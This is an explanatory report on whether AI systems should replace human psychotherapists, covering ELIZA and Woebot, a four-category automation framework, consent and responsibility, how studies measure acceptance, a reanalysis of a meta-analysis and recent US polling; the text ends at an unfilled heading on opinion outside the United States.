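# Should AI systems replace human psychotherapists? What clients and clinicians accept, and the case for keeping a human involved

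## What an AI therapist is, and how replacing a therapist differs from assisting one

Psychotherapy, or talk therapy, is a treatment for emotional distress and mental disorders in which a trained person helps a client mainly by talking with them. An AI therapist is a computer program that conducts these conversations itself. Such programs have existed since the 1960s, but for most of that time they could only return phrases that people had prepared. Large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, can write a new reply to whatever a user types. People now confide in them through both commercial mental health products and general assistants such as ChatGPT.

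Since the first AI therapy programs appeared, clinicians, researchers and developers have disagreed about whether such systems should replace human therapists, partly because the terms are imprecise. "AI therapist" can mean a chatbot that follows a decision tree or a model that generates its own replies in long conversations. "Replace" can mean that a clinic dismisses its therapists, or that a person uses a chatbot because no clinic can see them for months.

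### What a therapist does

In *Waiting for a digital therapist*, Grodniewicz and Hohol (2023) start from the American Psychological Association's description of psychotherapy as communication between patients and therapists that aims to relieve distress, find solutions to problems such as grief or an unhappy job, and change ways of thinking and acting that stop people from working and enjoying their relationships. The association says this differs from talking with a friend because the therapist has specialised training, therapy concerns only the client's well-being, and the two agree on a structure, usually regular appointments of a set length.

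Treatment normally begins with assessment. In *Find a CBT Therapist*, the Association for Behavioral and Cognitive Therapies tells patients to treat the first session as a trial on both sides, after which the therapist may refer them to someone more suitable. Over the next few sessions, the therapist asks specific questions about what brought the person in. The two then agree on which problem to work on, by what method and for roughly how long. Most of the treatment is repeated conversation that follows this plan. Throughout, the therapist watches for signs that the client may harm themselves or someone else, or is getting worse, and responds with an extra session, a referral or an emergency call. A program that only produces text cannot fulfill this last duty without other people or systems behind it, because the duty requires action outside the conversation.

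According to the National Institute of Mental Health's *Psychotherapies*, most therapy takes place when a licensed mental health professional meets a patient, individually or in a group. Psychologists, psychiatrists and counsellors are among those who hold such licences. A licence shows that the clinician has been trained. It also lets a client who is harmed complain about a named person, whose licence the licensing board can revoke.

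The therapeutic alliance is the working bond between client and therapist, together with their agreement on goals and tasks. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire after a session, such as the commonly used Working Alliance Inventory. The alliance matters to the question of AI because nobody has settled why therapy works. Grodniewicz and Hohol cite an estimate of more than 500 therapeutic approaches and describe a century of argument over whether the benefit comes from their particular techniques or from things they share, such as a supportive relationship and the expectation of getting better. If the benefit comes mostly from technique, a program that applies the technique correctly might do as well as a person. If it comes mostly from the relationship, the program's success would depend largely on whether a client can form one with software and whether it would have the same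 effect.

### From ELIZA to language models

The oldest program in this line is ELIZA, by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained in plain language how it works, hoping that readers who understood it would stop being dazzled. The program scans a typed sentence from left to right for keywords, giving priority to higher-ranked ones. Each keyword has templates that cut the sentence into parts, and each template has rules for building a reply from those parts. One template looks for any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". It cuts "It seems that you hate me" into four parts, and the program then drops the first, swaps the pronouns and adds a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you", without using the meaning of "hate". If the program finds no keyword, it prints a remark with no content or returns to something the user typed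 earlier.

Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a Rogerian therapist, who hands much of what the client says back to the client, and the reason was practical. If someone mentions a long boat ride and a psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a purpose. From almost anyone else the reply would sound ignorant. The user, in other words, supplies the understanding. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues from the paper's title and a recently discovered manuscript that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on how people and machines converse, and never set out to make a chatbot, let alone a therapist. Users took it for one anyway. Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could be alone with it, as Khullar recounts in *Can A.I. Treat Mental Illness?*

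Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had worked with Weizenbaum for a time, proposed using such a program as treatment. According to the 99% Invisible podcast episode *The ELIZA Effect*, Colby had worked in a big public psychiatric hospital where patients were lucky to get one session with a therapist a month. In February 1966, a month after Weizenbaum's paper, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) suggested in *A computer method of psychotherapy* that a computer could handle several hundred patients an hour. They added, in a passage that Khullar quotes, that the human therapist "would not be replaced" and would become more efficient, no longer limited to treating one patient at a time.

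Weizenbaum and Colby fell out, partly over credit for the program and partly over whether anyone should use it. McCorduck, who worked at Stanford in those years, recalls in *The Promise of the Doctor Program* (2020) Weizenbaum warning that machines must not intrude on therapy, and Colby answering that a machine was surely better than no help. McCorduck sided with Colby. Weizenbaum was asking whether a machine belongs in the therapist's role, while Colby was asking what the patient would get instead.

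For decades afterwards, the usable programs were still scripted. Woebot, one of the best known, took users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and test the thoughts that add to their distress. Grodniewicz and Hohol reproduce a sample conversation in which the user types a first complaint and then mostly taps ready-made answers, often with only one to choose from. When the user enters "Nobody loves me", Woebot asks whether the thought assumes that one bad event means things will stay bad, and calls this error overgeneralisation. People wrote all of Woebot's lines in advance, so a clinician could have read the whole script before any client did.

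No one can read the replies of a system built on a large language model in advance, because they do not exist until the client types. Generating replies this way lets the system respond to situations its developers never thought of, but it also means the system can invent facts or answer unpredictably. The University of Utah's *How far can automation and AI support psychotherapy?* lists both risks for people who use ChatGPT for counselling. The systems vary widely. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support (2026)*, which sets out a method for testing them on simulated patients, covers systems ranging from a general assistant with a one-line therapeutic instruction to Ash, a model that its developer adapted specifically for therapy.

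### Four categories of automation

Asking which part of the work the software does eases much of the confusion over what counts as an AI therapist. *A Framework for Automation in Psychotherapy* (Imel, Creed and colleagues, 2025; printed in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, April 2026) divides the field this way. Vivek Srikumar, a computer scientist on the team, compares the scheme to automation in cars, where driver assistance arrived gradually and full self-driving is the far end.

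Their Category A covers scripted systems, in which people write all the content and software selects what to show based on a menu choice or what the client types. Woebot's thought exercise is an example.

In Category B the AI evaluates therapists and never addresses the client. It may summarise or score a session, or give the therapist feedback, sometimes during the session itself. *Scaling Therapy Supervision (2026)*, for example, used language models to judge how faithfully therapists kept to cognitive therapy for psychosis, on a 60-item scale covering areas such as agenda setting, collaboration and homework. It left out the scale's overall ratings because those call for a general impression, whereas the other items can each be checked against the session. This category is attractive because human evaluation is so slow and costly that most therapists rarely get any.

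Category C covers AI that assists the therapist with the treatment itself. The software might suggest an intervention, a question about something the client has just mentioned, or more empathic wording, and the therapist delivers the care. *Deep learning-based dimensional emotion recognition for conversational agent-based cognitive behavioral therapy* describes software that estimates a client's emotional state from written answers and passes the estimate to the clinician. It also identifies the risk that the clinician's own assessment of the client may shift towards the software's, even when the software is wrong.

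In Category D, the AI provides therapy directly and composes what the client reads or hears. *Mind Companion (2026)* is one example, a talking avatar on a phone that draws on therapeutic literature, tracks the client's emotions and monitors for safety. Professional psychotherapists compared single replies and rated the system's verbal content as equal to or better than that of human therapists. This comparison doesn't show how well the system handles assessment, planning and risk, which depend on what happens across many replies. The developers intend the system for supervised use in clinics.

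Accounts of Category D differ on whether a human supervises the AI. The University of Utah describes an agent that works "possibly with supervision", while *The Therabot Is In*, an Association for Psychological Science teaching column on the framework, assumes human oversight at varying levels. So the category covers both agents that a clinician watches closely and agents that nobody watches. Both are *autonomous therapy agents*, meaning AI systems that conduct therapeutic conversations themselves, with no human deciding what they say in each exchange, even if someone reviews the conversations afterwards. A scripted chatbot is not one, because people have already chosen every sentence it can show. *AI assistance* means AI that does part of the work around or inside therapy, such as intake, notes, feedback or suggested wording, while a human therapist delivers the care. It includes Categories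 B and C as well as plain administration.

Zac Imel, the lead author, co-founded Lyssn, a Seattle company that develops AI tools for improving the quality of behavioural health services, which is Category B work. He also names evaluation and training as areas where language models can help without coming close to replacing therapists. He may well be right, and the four categories do not depend on this view, but his connection to Lyssn is a reason to give the recommendation less weight than the categories.

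Srikumar points out that the same questions about consent and responsibility arise in every category and have different consequences in each. The team raises them without assigning answers. Law varies from place to place, but if responsibility follows control over what reaches the client, the allocation comes out roughly like this:

| Category | Who chooses the client's words from the therapist's side | Who answers for a mistake | Whose consent it needs |
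|---|---|---|---|
| A. Scripted system | The script's writers | The company behind the script, and any clinic that prescribes it | The client's |
| B. AI evaluates therapists | The therapist | The therapist for the care; the employer for how it uses the scores | The client's, for the recording; the therapist's, for the scoring |
| C. AI assists therapists | The therapist, with suggestions in view | The therapist | The client's, and the therapist's where an employer supplies the tool |
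| D. AI provides therapy | The model | The developer and whoever offers the agent to clients, plus a supervising clinician if there is one | The client's, with knowledge that no person is composing the replies |

Category B looks harmless to the client but exposes everything the client said. For this reason, *Scaling Therapy Supervision* ran its models on local machines and kept transcripts away from the commercial assistants used for code and prose. The problem with Category D is consent. Clients cannot meaningfully consent without knowing what they are talking to, and the University of Utah notes that users, and even health systems, often do not know which of these technologies they are using. According to the paper on emotion recognition, the law already requires a clinician to be ultimately responsible for treatment. Where that is so, the rule protects people inside a health service,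 but someone using an app alone may have no clinician to hold responsible.

### What counts as replacement

People use "replace" for at least three changes, and the three can come apart.

AI assists a therapist when it takes over some of the therapist's tasks but the client still has a therapist. *Pragmatic AI-augmentation in mental healthcare* lists candidate tasks such as screening, sending out questionnaires before and after sessions, and analysing how a patient talks. *I Really Feel Heard by AI*, a study of users in China and the UK, draws on the work of Zeavin, who sees therapy as always having had three parts: a patient, a therapist and a medium between them, whether speech, letters or a screen. On this account, the medium is now taking over the therapist's functions of listening, responding and keeping continuity, and the result is a "doctorless patient". A clinic that automates one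 task at a time could reach this point without ever deciding to replace its therapists.

Software can also take over a therapist's job. Suppose a clinic has ten therapists with 25 clients each and brings in agents that let one therapist oversee 100 clients. The same software would let the clinic treat 1,000 people with its current staff, or keep its 250 clients and let seven therapists go, with some capacity to spare. Colby's forecast is compatible with either outcome. According to his 2001 obituary in the Los Angeles Times, he expected that as insurers cut therapists' fees, many therapists would use programs to see several patients an hour instead of one.

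From the client's side, *replacement* in the strict sense means that an AI system treats a person whom a human therapist would otherwise have treated. In the clinic that grew to 1,000 clients, the original 250 may have lost most of their time with a human therapist, and to that extent the agents have replaced one. If the 750 newcomers would otherwise have had no care, the agents have not replaced a therapist for them, whether or not the care they receive is good.

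In a trial published in 1990, Paulette Selmi randomly assigned patients with depression to six sessions of CBT delivered by a computer program, six sessions with a human therapist, or a waiting list, according to Psychiatric Times. Only the comparison with the therapist bears on whether a program could replace one. The comparison with the waiting list tests whether the program is better than waiting without treatment, and a program could do much better than that but still worse than a therapist.

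Waiting lists also make it harder to tell assisting from replacing. If a person uses an agent for four months and still sees a therapist on the date originally planned, the agent has added to their care. If the clinic takes them off the list because they are now "in treatment", the agent has replaced a therapist, even though they didn't have one when they started using it. The same can happen across a whole health system. *The ELIZA Effect* raises the worry that if people come to see chatbots as a workable substitute, efforts to expand access to full care may stall. Chatbots can then prolong the shortage of therapists, which is Colby's argument for using them.

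For the same reason, a developer's assurance that a product is no replacement for a therapist settles little. Alison Darcy, the founder of Woebot's company, has given that assurance, as Colby and colleagues did in 1966. She may honestly intend that, but clinics, insurers and clients decide what the product displaces. Woebot gained 50,000 users in its first five days. Marketing has not always matched the assurances. Grodniewicz and Hohol found Woebot presented as a "personal mental health ally" on a website that also advertised having no appointments or waiting rooms, and the makers of another chatbot, Tess, advertised it as 98% cheaper than face-to-face therapy. Both pitches invite the customer to compare the product with a therapist. Grodniewicz and Hohol also identify a bad inference that often comes with such pitches, that a chatbot has good evidence behind it because it uses the principles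 of a therapy that does. The evidence for the therapy comes from trained therapists working over many sessions, and does not by itself show that the chatbot works.

### Who decides what the client hears

A man who sees a therapist every Tuesday might also talk to a chatbot at weekends, with the therapist's knowledge, about the exercises he and the therapist have agreed on. The therapist has approved this arrangement but does not choose the chatbot's words. Its writers choose them if it is scripted, and the model generates them if it runs on one. A language-model chatbot is therefore an autonomous therapy agent during those conversations, but it does not replace the therapist, because the man has kept his weekly sessions. It would start to replace the therapist if those sessions became monthly because the chatbot was covering the gap. Having a human in the loop requires a named, qualified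 person who can see what the AI does with the client, can change or stop it, and answers for the result. A therapist who knows about the chatbot but cannot open its transcripts can neither see nor change what it does, so the therapist's knowledge alone does not put a human in the loop.

A client might talk only to an agent, with a clinician reading the transcripts the next morning. The model chooses every sentence, but the clinician still has real authority, because they decide some hours later whether there will be another conversation and on what terms. If the clinician can also change the agent's instructions or take over, and is responsible for the outcome, there is a human in the loop even though the agent is autonomous. The delay matters little when the subject is procrastination. But when a client writes at eleven at night about wanting to die, the only reply that can help in time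 is one the clinician has not seen. How quickly and closely a clinician must review conversations for oversight to do any good is a separate question. Whether the agent has replaced a therapist depends on whether the client would otherwise have had one, which can't be determined from the transcripts.

When a therapist reads out replies that an AI has written, the arrangement is nominally Category C. But delivering care means judging what to say, so the AI is only assisting as long as the therapist rejects some suggestions, rewrites others and has reasons for accepting the rest. If the therapist reads out whatever appears on the screen, the model is making the decisions, and by the definition above the client is talking to an autonomous therapy agent. This is easy to miss because the arrangement looks like the safest of the four, with a licensed person in the room speaking every word. An observer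 could not easily detect the difference from a single session, since a good suggestion sounds the same whether or not the therapist has weighed it. The client has good reason to believe that the therapist is choosing the words, so they have not consented to this arrangement unless they know where the words come from.

In the last and least structured case, someone starts using a general assistant as a therapist. The model generates the replies within limits the company set through training and standing instructions, and the user can also steer it, perhaps by asking it to play a therapist or to stop suggesting professional help. No clinician takes part. While the conversation is therapeutic, the assistant functions as an autonomous therapy agent, whatever the company built it to do. As in therapy, and unlike in friendship, the attention goes entirely to the user. But the assistant lacks a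 therapist's professional training and the agreed structure of therapy, and it need not use any method with evidence behind it. Whether it replaces a therapist depends on the user's situation. It does for someone who cancelled their sessions to save the fee, but not for someone who could never get an appointment, although both may receive much the same replies.

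## What "acceptance" means and how studies measure it

Whether AI replaces therapists depends partly on whether clients will accept it, but researchers use "acceptance" for at least six different measures. Békés and Aafjes‐van Doorn (2026), in *Who Wants to Have an AI Therapist?*, define it as the degree to which people find a technology useful, user-friendly and worth adopting. Other researchers count how many people have talked to a chatbot about their problems, or ask users afterwards how satisfied they were. The same person can score high on one measure and low on another, so a finding that "people accept AI therapy" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure the researchers used.

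### Six measures under one word

An attitude is a general judgement, and a person can hold one without any plan to act on it. Rackoff, Zhang and Newman (2025), in *Chatbot-delivered mental health support*, asked 428 students at a US university what seeking help from a chatbot would be like if they had a mental health concern. The students rated the idea from 1 to 7 on nine scales between opposite words, such as "useless" and "useful". Comfort is narrower and concerns how someone expects to feel during the conversation. In a survey of UK students that Rackoff and colleagues cite, 37% said they would feel comfortable talking to a chatbot about their mental health.

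Questions about intention measure what a person plans to do. In *Counselor type (Human/AI) and consultation intention*, Zhang and Lian (2025) had people in China read a counsellor's answer to an imagined problem. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they were "very willing to accept" the answer and would keep talking to that counsellor.

Preference is different because it needs at least two options. Arbanas, Periša and colleagues (2025), in *Patients prefer human psychiatrists over chatbots*, asked psychiatric outpatients in Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina whom they found it easier to ask about their mental problems. About 49% named their psychiatrist and 12.5% named ChatGPT. Ease is only one reason to prefer something. Choice experiments, in which people pick between described services, more closely resemble an actual decision.

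People can only judge their satisfaction with a treatment after they have tried it. Danieli, Ciulli and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Conversational Artificial Intelligence in the Treatment of Stress*, ended an eight-week trial in Italy by asking participants how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that they were satisfied overall with their treatment. Actual use is a matter of fact, though surveys depend on what people remember and report. Rackoff and colleagues asked the students in their study whether they had sought mental health support from a chatbot in the past 12 months, and 5% said they had.

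Suppose a student who cannot sleep types her worries into ChatGPT at two in the morning. The reply calms her, and she would rate her satisfaction 4 out of 5. She expects to use it again because nobody else is awake at that hour. Yet she may think chatbots are generally a poor source of help, and she would see a counsellor if her university offered her one. Her flatmate thinks chatbots are an excellent idea and would be comfortable talking to one, but has never needed to. A survey of use would count the student as accepting AI and the flatmate as not, while a survey of attitudes would probably do the reverse.

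Real samples have similar gaps. Rackoff and colleagues cite a late 2022 study of South African students in which 35% thought they were somewhat or very likely to use a chatbot for mental health support, but only 4.5% had done so. In the Italian trial, one group's only treatment was TEO, a chatbot app for stress and anxiety. On average, they rated their treatment 4.29 out of 5 for both satisfaction and usefulness. When the question named the app, they rated its usefulness 3.29 and their willingness to download it for personal use 3.14. The one-point difference in usefulness may come from the structure and attention of taking part in a trial, but its size is uncertain because the group had only eight people.

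Low use does not necessarily mean rejection. Of the 282 US students who had used neither a chatbot nor ordinary services, 72% cited a lack of need as a reason for not using a chatbot, and 26% doubted that it would help. Reported use also varies greatly with the sample. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that 40% of a group of first-year applied psychology students had used chatbots this way, and the adult surveys it reviews range from 24% to 49%. The highest figure comes from a sample in which everyone had a past or present mental health condition. Some of the rise from 5% in early 2024 is probably real, but psychology students and people with a diagnosis were always more likely to have tried chatbots.

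Acceptance also depends on what people are judging. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy*, healthy adults rated app-based interventions 3.3 on average, chatbots 2.72 and robots 2.29 on the same scale. Many people who answer such questions have never tried any of these tools, so participants in *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, a Hong Kong study, talked to a simulated counselling chatbot before answering.

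### The technology acceptance models

Many surveys take their questions from one of two models. In the technology acceptance model (TAM), which Fred Davis proposed in 1989, a person's intention to use a technology depends on whether they believe it is useful and easy to use, and that intention leads to use. The unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT) keeps both beliefs under other names and adds two influences: whether people who matter to the user think they should use the technology, and whether the user has the equipment and help to do so.

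Respondents rate their agreement with statements about each belief, and researchers add up the scores. *Behavioral intention to use mental health chatbots in Saudi Arabia* surveyed 533 people using a modified UTAUT. About 30% agreed that a chatbot could improve their psychological well-being, and 51% agreed that learning to use one for support would be easy for them. Yet the researchers classed 69% as having high intention to use one, which may be partly because they counted every score above 5 as high.

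Some researchers add trust to the list of influences. *Trust, Anxious Attachment, and Conversational AI Adoption Intentions in Digital Counseling* defines trust as confidence in something and readiness to rely on it, and tests whether it predicts the intention to adopt a counselling chatbot. The paper therefore treats trust as a possible cause of acceptance rather than a form of it.

These models help explain why someone adopts a tool, but they cover only one technology at a time. A person can find a chatbot useful, easy to use and worth having and still prefer a human therapist. To learn whether people would accept AI in place of a therapist, researchers have to measure both options in the same way.

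### Comparing the scores

Studies that measure both options use different scales, some with five points and some with seven. Researchers make the results comparable by calculating an effect size, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the spread of individual scores). Here, a negative effect size means AI scored lower than the alternative.

The US students gave mental health professionals an average attitude score of 5.78 and chatbots 3.40, a difference of −2.38 points. The standard deviations were 1.08 and 1.18, or about 1.13 combined, so the standardized difference is about −2.1 (−2.38 divided by 1.13). By convention, a magnitude of 0.8 counts as large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a professional would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a chatbot about 93% of the time. Rackoff and colleagues report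 a standardized difference of 1.18, which does not match their averages and standard deviations.

In contrast, a 2024 Saudi study by Kuhail and colleagues found higher satisfaction with AI counselling (3.46 on a five-point scale) than with human counselling (3.09). Dividing the difference of 0.37 by a combined standard deviation of about 1.19 gives an effect size of about +0.31, which means a random rating of the AI would be higher than a random rating of the human about 59% of the time.

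*A Meta-Analysis of the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy* (Fan, Xie and Xia, 2026), the main attempt to combine this research, includes both studies. Fan, Xie and Xia searched five databases, found 2,735 records, and kept ten studies, published between 2017 and 2025, that used rating scales to compare a conversational AI with a conventional form of help. The average of the ten effect sizes, corrected for small samples, was −0.171 (95% interval −0.908 to 0.566), which is not statistically significant.

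The total of 1,967 participants counts some people twice. It adds up the AI and comparison groups in every study, and the 428 US students and 89 psychiatric patients rated both options, so they are in both groups. At most 1,450 different people took part.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal acceptance

A non-significant result means that the data do not rule out a difference of zero, but they do not rule out many other differences either. At the lower end of the interval, a random rating of the conventional option would be higher than a random rating of the AI about 74% of the time. At the upper end, the AI's rating would be higher about 66% of the time. To show that people accept both about equally, researchers would choose a margin in advance, perhaps 0.2 in either direction, and check that the whole interval fits inside it. This interval is nearly four times as wide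 as that margin allows.

The studies' results also vary far more than chance would explain. I², which estimates the share of variation that reflects real differences between studies, is 98%. Individual effect sizes range from about −2.1 to about +1.1. Their average is close to zero because positive and negative results offset each other, so it hides how much the studies differ.

Fan and colleagues say that their result does not show the two options to be equivalent. They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low, the lowest grade on their scale, because of the inconsistency, the mixture of tools, populations and measures, the wide interval, and signs that small studies with unfavourable results may have gone unpublished. They also report that the average stays non-significant whichever single study they remove, and they call this robust. But the average ranges from −0.312 to 0.035 across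 these removals, so the only consistent result is the failure to find a significant difference.

### What the comparison was

Only six of the ten studies compare the acceptability of AI with that of a human professional. The other four compare it with bibliotherapy, or self-help reading. The best known of these four, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017), randomly assigned 70 people from a university community to two weeks with Woebot or to an ebook on depression among college students. Woebot users rated their overall satisfaction at 4.3 and ebook users at 3.4, an effect size of about +1.1. Attrition was also higher in the ebook group, at 31% against 9%. Like the waiting list in Selmi's trial, the ebook comparison doesn't show whether people find AI as acceptable as a therapist.

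Fan and colleagues compare AI separately with self-help reading and with human therapists. AI scores 0.470 above self-help reading (interval 0.012 to 0.928) and 0.589 below human therapists (interval −1.517 to 0.338). The overall figure of −0.171 combines these two results, so it would be different if the search had found one more study of either kind.

The same problem affects the comparison between kinds of AI. General chatbots such as ChatGPT scored 1.265 below the conventional option, while specialised mental health chatbots scored 0.295 above it. Fan and colleagues suggest that specialised tools make their purpose clearer and take less effort to use, since users can often pick from menus. However, all three studies of general chatbots compared them with humans, while four of the seven studies of specialised chatbots compared them with reading, an easier alternative to outscore. The kind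 of chatbot is therefore confounded with the alternative it was compared with, so we cannot tell from the data which made the difference.

Some studies compared specialised chatbots with reading material, which is easier competition than a human. Without those studies, three studies of specialised chatbots remain, with effect sizes of about +0.31, +0.09 and −0.08, and their simple average falls from +0.295 to about +0.1. The three studies of general chatbots still average about −1.26. Easier competition therefore explains some of the specialised chatbots' lead over reading material and humans combined, but most of the gap between the two kinds of chatbot remains.

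Other evidence casts doubt on whether the kind of chatbot is responsible. Arbanas and colleagues had patients try both ChatGPT and Pomozi, a Croatian platform built to give psychological support. The patients' satisfaction with answers about their disorder averaged 3.66 for each. The meta-analysis includes only the ChatGPT score. If it had used Pomozi's instead, the calculation would have included a specialised chatbot with a value of about −1.2.

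Fan and colleagues also find lower acceptance in later studies and suggest that the novelty may have worn off. But the studies of general chatbots all date from 2025 and the comparisons with reading from 2017 to 2022, so this trend has the same flaw. Their cultural comparison is weaker still because, as they point out, it relies on one study for all of Southern Europe and one for all of the Middle East.

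### The six studies with a human comparison

The figure −0.589 comes closest to the question of replacement, but the six studies behind it measure different things. A German study by Mühl and colleagues, for example, measured trust in voice-based AI therapists. The table gives all six, with effect sizes calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Fan and colleagues list.

| Study | Kind of AI | What people rated | Measure | Human | AI | Effect size |
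|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rackoff and colleagues, US | General | The idea of seeking help | Attitude (1–7) | 5.78 | 3.40 | −2.10 |
| Arbanas and colleagues, Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina | General | Answers about their own disorder | Satisfaction (1–5) | 4.67 | 3.66 | −1.15 |
| Zhang and Lian, China | General | One answer to an imagined break-up | Intention (1–7) | 5.58 | 5.01 | −0.52 |
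| Mühl and colleagues, Germany | Specialised | A therapist, human or voicebot | Trust (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.54 | −0.08 |
| Danieli and colleagues, Italy | Specialised | Eight weeks of treatment | Satisfaction (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.29 | +0.09 |
| Kuhail and colleagues, Saudi Arabia | Specialised | Counselling | Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.09 | 3.46 | +0.31 |

The largest gap is in attitude. Most of the US students had never used a chatbot for support, so they were judging the idea of it. They also answered all the questions about ordinary services before those about chatbots, which may have encouraged them to compare the two. The lower rating for AI does not seem limited to students, though. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of 1,805 US adults that used an adapted version of the same scale, AI scored 1.72 points below human professionals.

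Arbanas and colleagues measured patients' satisfaction with answers about their disorder and medication, not with therapy. The patients asked ChatGPT the same questions they had asked their own psychiatrist, so they were comparing a doctor who knew them with a single exchange with software. Patients who disliked their psychiatrist would be less likely to still attend the clinic and take part in the study.

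In Zhang and Lian's experiment, the human and the AI gave the same answer, written by ChatGPT, and only the counsellor's name and description changed. So the effect size of −0.52 measures how people react to being told that the counsellor is an AI, not the quality of its answer. The meta-analysis uses only the break-up scenario from their first experiment. In the other scenario, a factual question about exposure therapy, the gap was about half as large and not significant. Even in the break-up scenario, the AI averaged 5.01 on a scale whose midpoint is 4. Most of these participants were probably willing to go on talking to the AI, and a study that measured only reactions to the AI would have found fairly high acceptance.

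Of the six studies, those measuring attitude and intention favour the human, but the three measuring satisfaction range from −1.15 to +0.31. Satisfaction therefore does not reliably favour AI, and the studies do not show that people judge AI harshly before using it and kindly afterwards. The measure is also confounded with the kind of chatbot, because only general chatbots appear in the attitude and intention studies. Trust may not belong in the set if it is a cause of acceptance. Excluding the German study lowers the simple average from about −0.58 to about −0.67.

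The Italian trial has the design needed to test replacement. Danieli and colleagues randomly assigned people with stress and mild-to-moderate anxiety to groups that included eight weeks of remote cognitive behavioural therapy with a human therapist, or TEO alone. But its contribution to the six rests on 15 people in one group and 8 in the other, and only people who finished gave a satisfaction score. Several left the TEO group, two of them because the app fell well short of their expectations. If those two had stayed and scored it 1 out of 5, the group's average would have dropped from 4.29 to about 3.6, below the 4.21 for therapy with a human.

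## What the public and therapy clients say about a fully autonomous AI therapist

In spring 2026 the polling company YouGov asked about replacement more directly than most surveys do. It asked American adults how comfortable they would be with an AI therapist instead of an in-person visit if they wanted therapy. Two-thirds (66%) said they would be uncomfortable, including 49% who would be very uncomfortable. Only 23% said they would be comfortable, including 8% who would be very comfortable. YouGov surveys about 1,100 members of a volunteer online panel and weights their answers to match the adult citizen population. The margin of error is about four percentage points, far too small to explain the 43-point gap between the uncomfortable and comfortable groups.

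The question measures comfort, but it comes close to measuring attitudes to replacement because respondents weigh the AI against a visit they would otherwise have had. However, the options differ in format as well as in whether the therapist is human. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, a questionnaire from an earlier wave, the AI option was "using a smartphone app and working with an AI (artificial intelligence) therapist". Someone who would not want to see even a human therapist on a screen would also answer "uncomfortable", so some of the 66% may object to the phone as much as to the AI. The earlier wording also left open whether a clinician would supervise the AI, and respondents who assumed so may have felt more comfortable than those who imagined an unsupervised one.

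In the 2026 polling, 55% of Americans also said AI is worse than professionals at conducting therapy, while 14% said it is about equal and 10% said it is better. Asked about ten years from now, 50% still expected AI to be worse, 14% expected it to be about equal and 15% expected it to be much better. Men account for most of the expected improvement, with 53% saying AI is worse today and 43% saying it will be worse in ten years. Among women, the figure is 57% both times. Some of the people who expect no improvement may think the technology will develop slowly, and better AI could change their minds. Others may see a human being as part of what therapy is, in which case better AI probably wouldn't persuade them.

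Only 6% told YouGov that they had used AI for therapy, and another 17% had not but would consider it. The combined 23% equals the share who would be comfortable, though the two groups may not be the same people. Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023), published less than three months after ChatGPT's release, had already reported that a large majority of Americans did not want to use a chatbot to support their mental health.

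### Younger adults are more open and more worried

Among adults under 30, 37% say they would be comfortable with an AI therapist, compared with 20% of older adults. In August 2025, 23% of under-30s and 13% of people aged 65 and over said so. The 14-point rise among under-30s is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If each survey included about 200 people under 30, the margin of error on the change is at least nine points in either direction.

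Young adults have also become more worried about AI's effect on mental health. In spring 2026, 45% of under-30s told YouGov they were very concerned that AI would make mental health problems worse, up from 29% in June 2025. Among all adults, the share rose from 35% to 43%. People can be both open to AI and worried about it. A student, for example, may trust herself to use a chatbot sensibly and still fear for an isolated friend who talks to one every night. Frequent users have also had more chances to see chatbots both help and fail.

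Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found similarly mixed views in a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. The survey asked whether chatbots do more to hurt or to help people who use them for support. For loneliness, 39% said hurt and 19% said help, compared with 36% and 17% for depression and 29% and 22% for stress. Between 27% and 33% were not sure, and no view had a majority. The table below shows how answers on depression varied by group, omitting people who said "neither" or did not answer.

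| Chatbots and depression | Do more to hurt (%) | Do more to help (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 36 | 17 | 33 |
| Ages 18–29 | 41 | 23 | 20 |
| Ages 30–49 | 36 | 20 | 30 |
| Ages 50–64 | 34 | 15 | 35 |
| Ages 65 and over | 32 | 8 | 46 |
| White | 39 | 14 | 34 |
| Hispanic | 31 | 22 | 32 |
| Black | 25 | 16 | 40 |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 26 | 30 | 27 |

Under-30s are the age group most likely to say that chatbots hurt people with depression, and also the most likely to say that chatbots help, because fewer of them are unsure. Among people who took a side, 64% of under-30s chose "hurt", compared with 80% of those aged 65 and over, which is consistent with under-30s' greater comfort with an AI therapist. On stress, under-30s were almost evenly divided, with 32% saying chatbots hurt and 30% saying they help.

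Asian adults were the only ethnic group to lean towards saying that chatbots help. They leaned most clearly that way on loneliness (37% help, 25% hurt) and stress (34% and 21%), but were almost evenly split on depression. Black adults were less likely than white adults to say that chatbots hurt people with depression (25% against 39%), but hardly more likely to say that they help (16% against 14%), so more of them took neither side. Kikuchi and colleagues found modest or no differences by gender, education or income.

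The Pew question is about the effect of chatbots on other people and doesn't mention therapists, so it measures a general attitude. Verasight's *A third of Americans view AI-as-therapist users negatively*, a May 2026 poll of 1,000 US adults, found that 35% have a negative view of people who use AI as a therapist or mentor and 10% have a positive one. Some users may therefore hide their use from pollsters as well as friends. Parents are even warier about chatbots for their children. *Mental health chatbots for kids?* (Powell, 2026) reports a survey in which 76% of parents were less than comfortable with the idea of their children using mental health chatbots.

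### Opinion outside the United States

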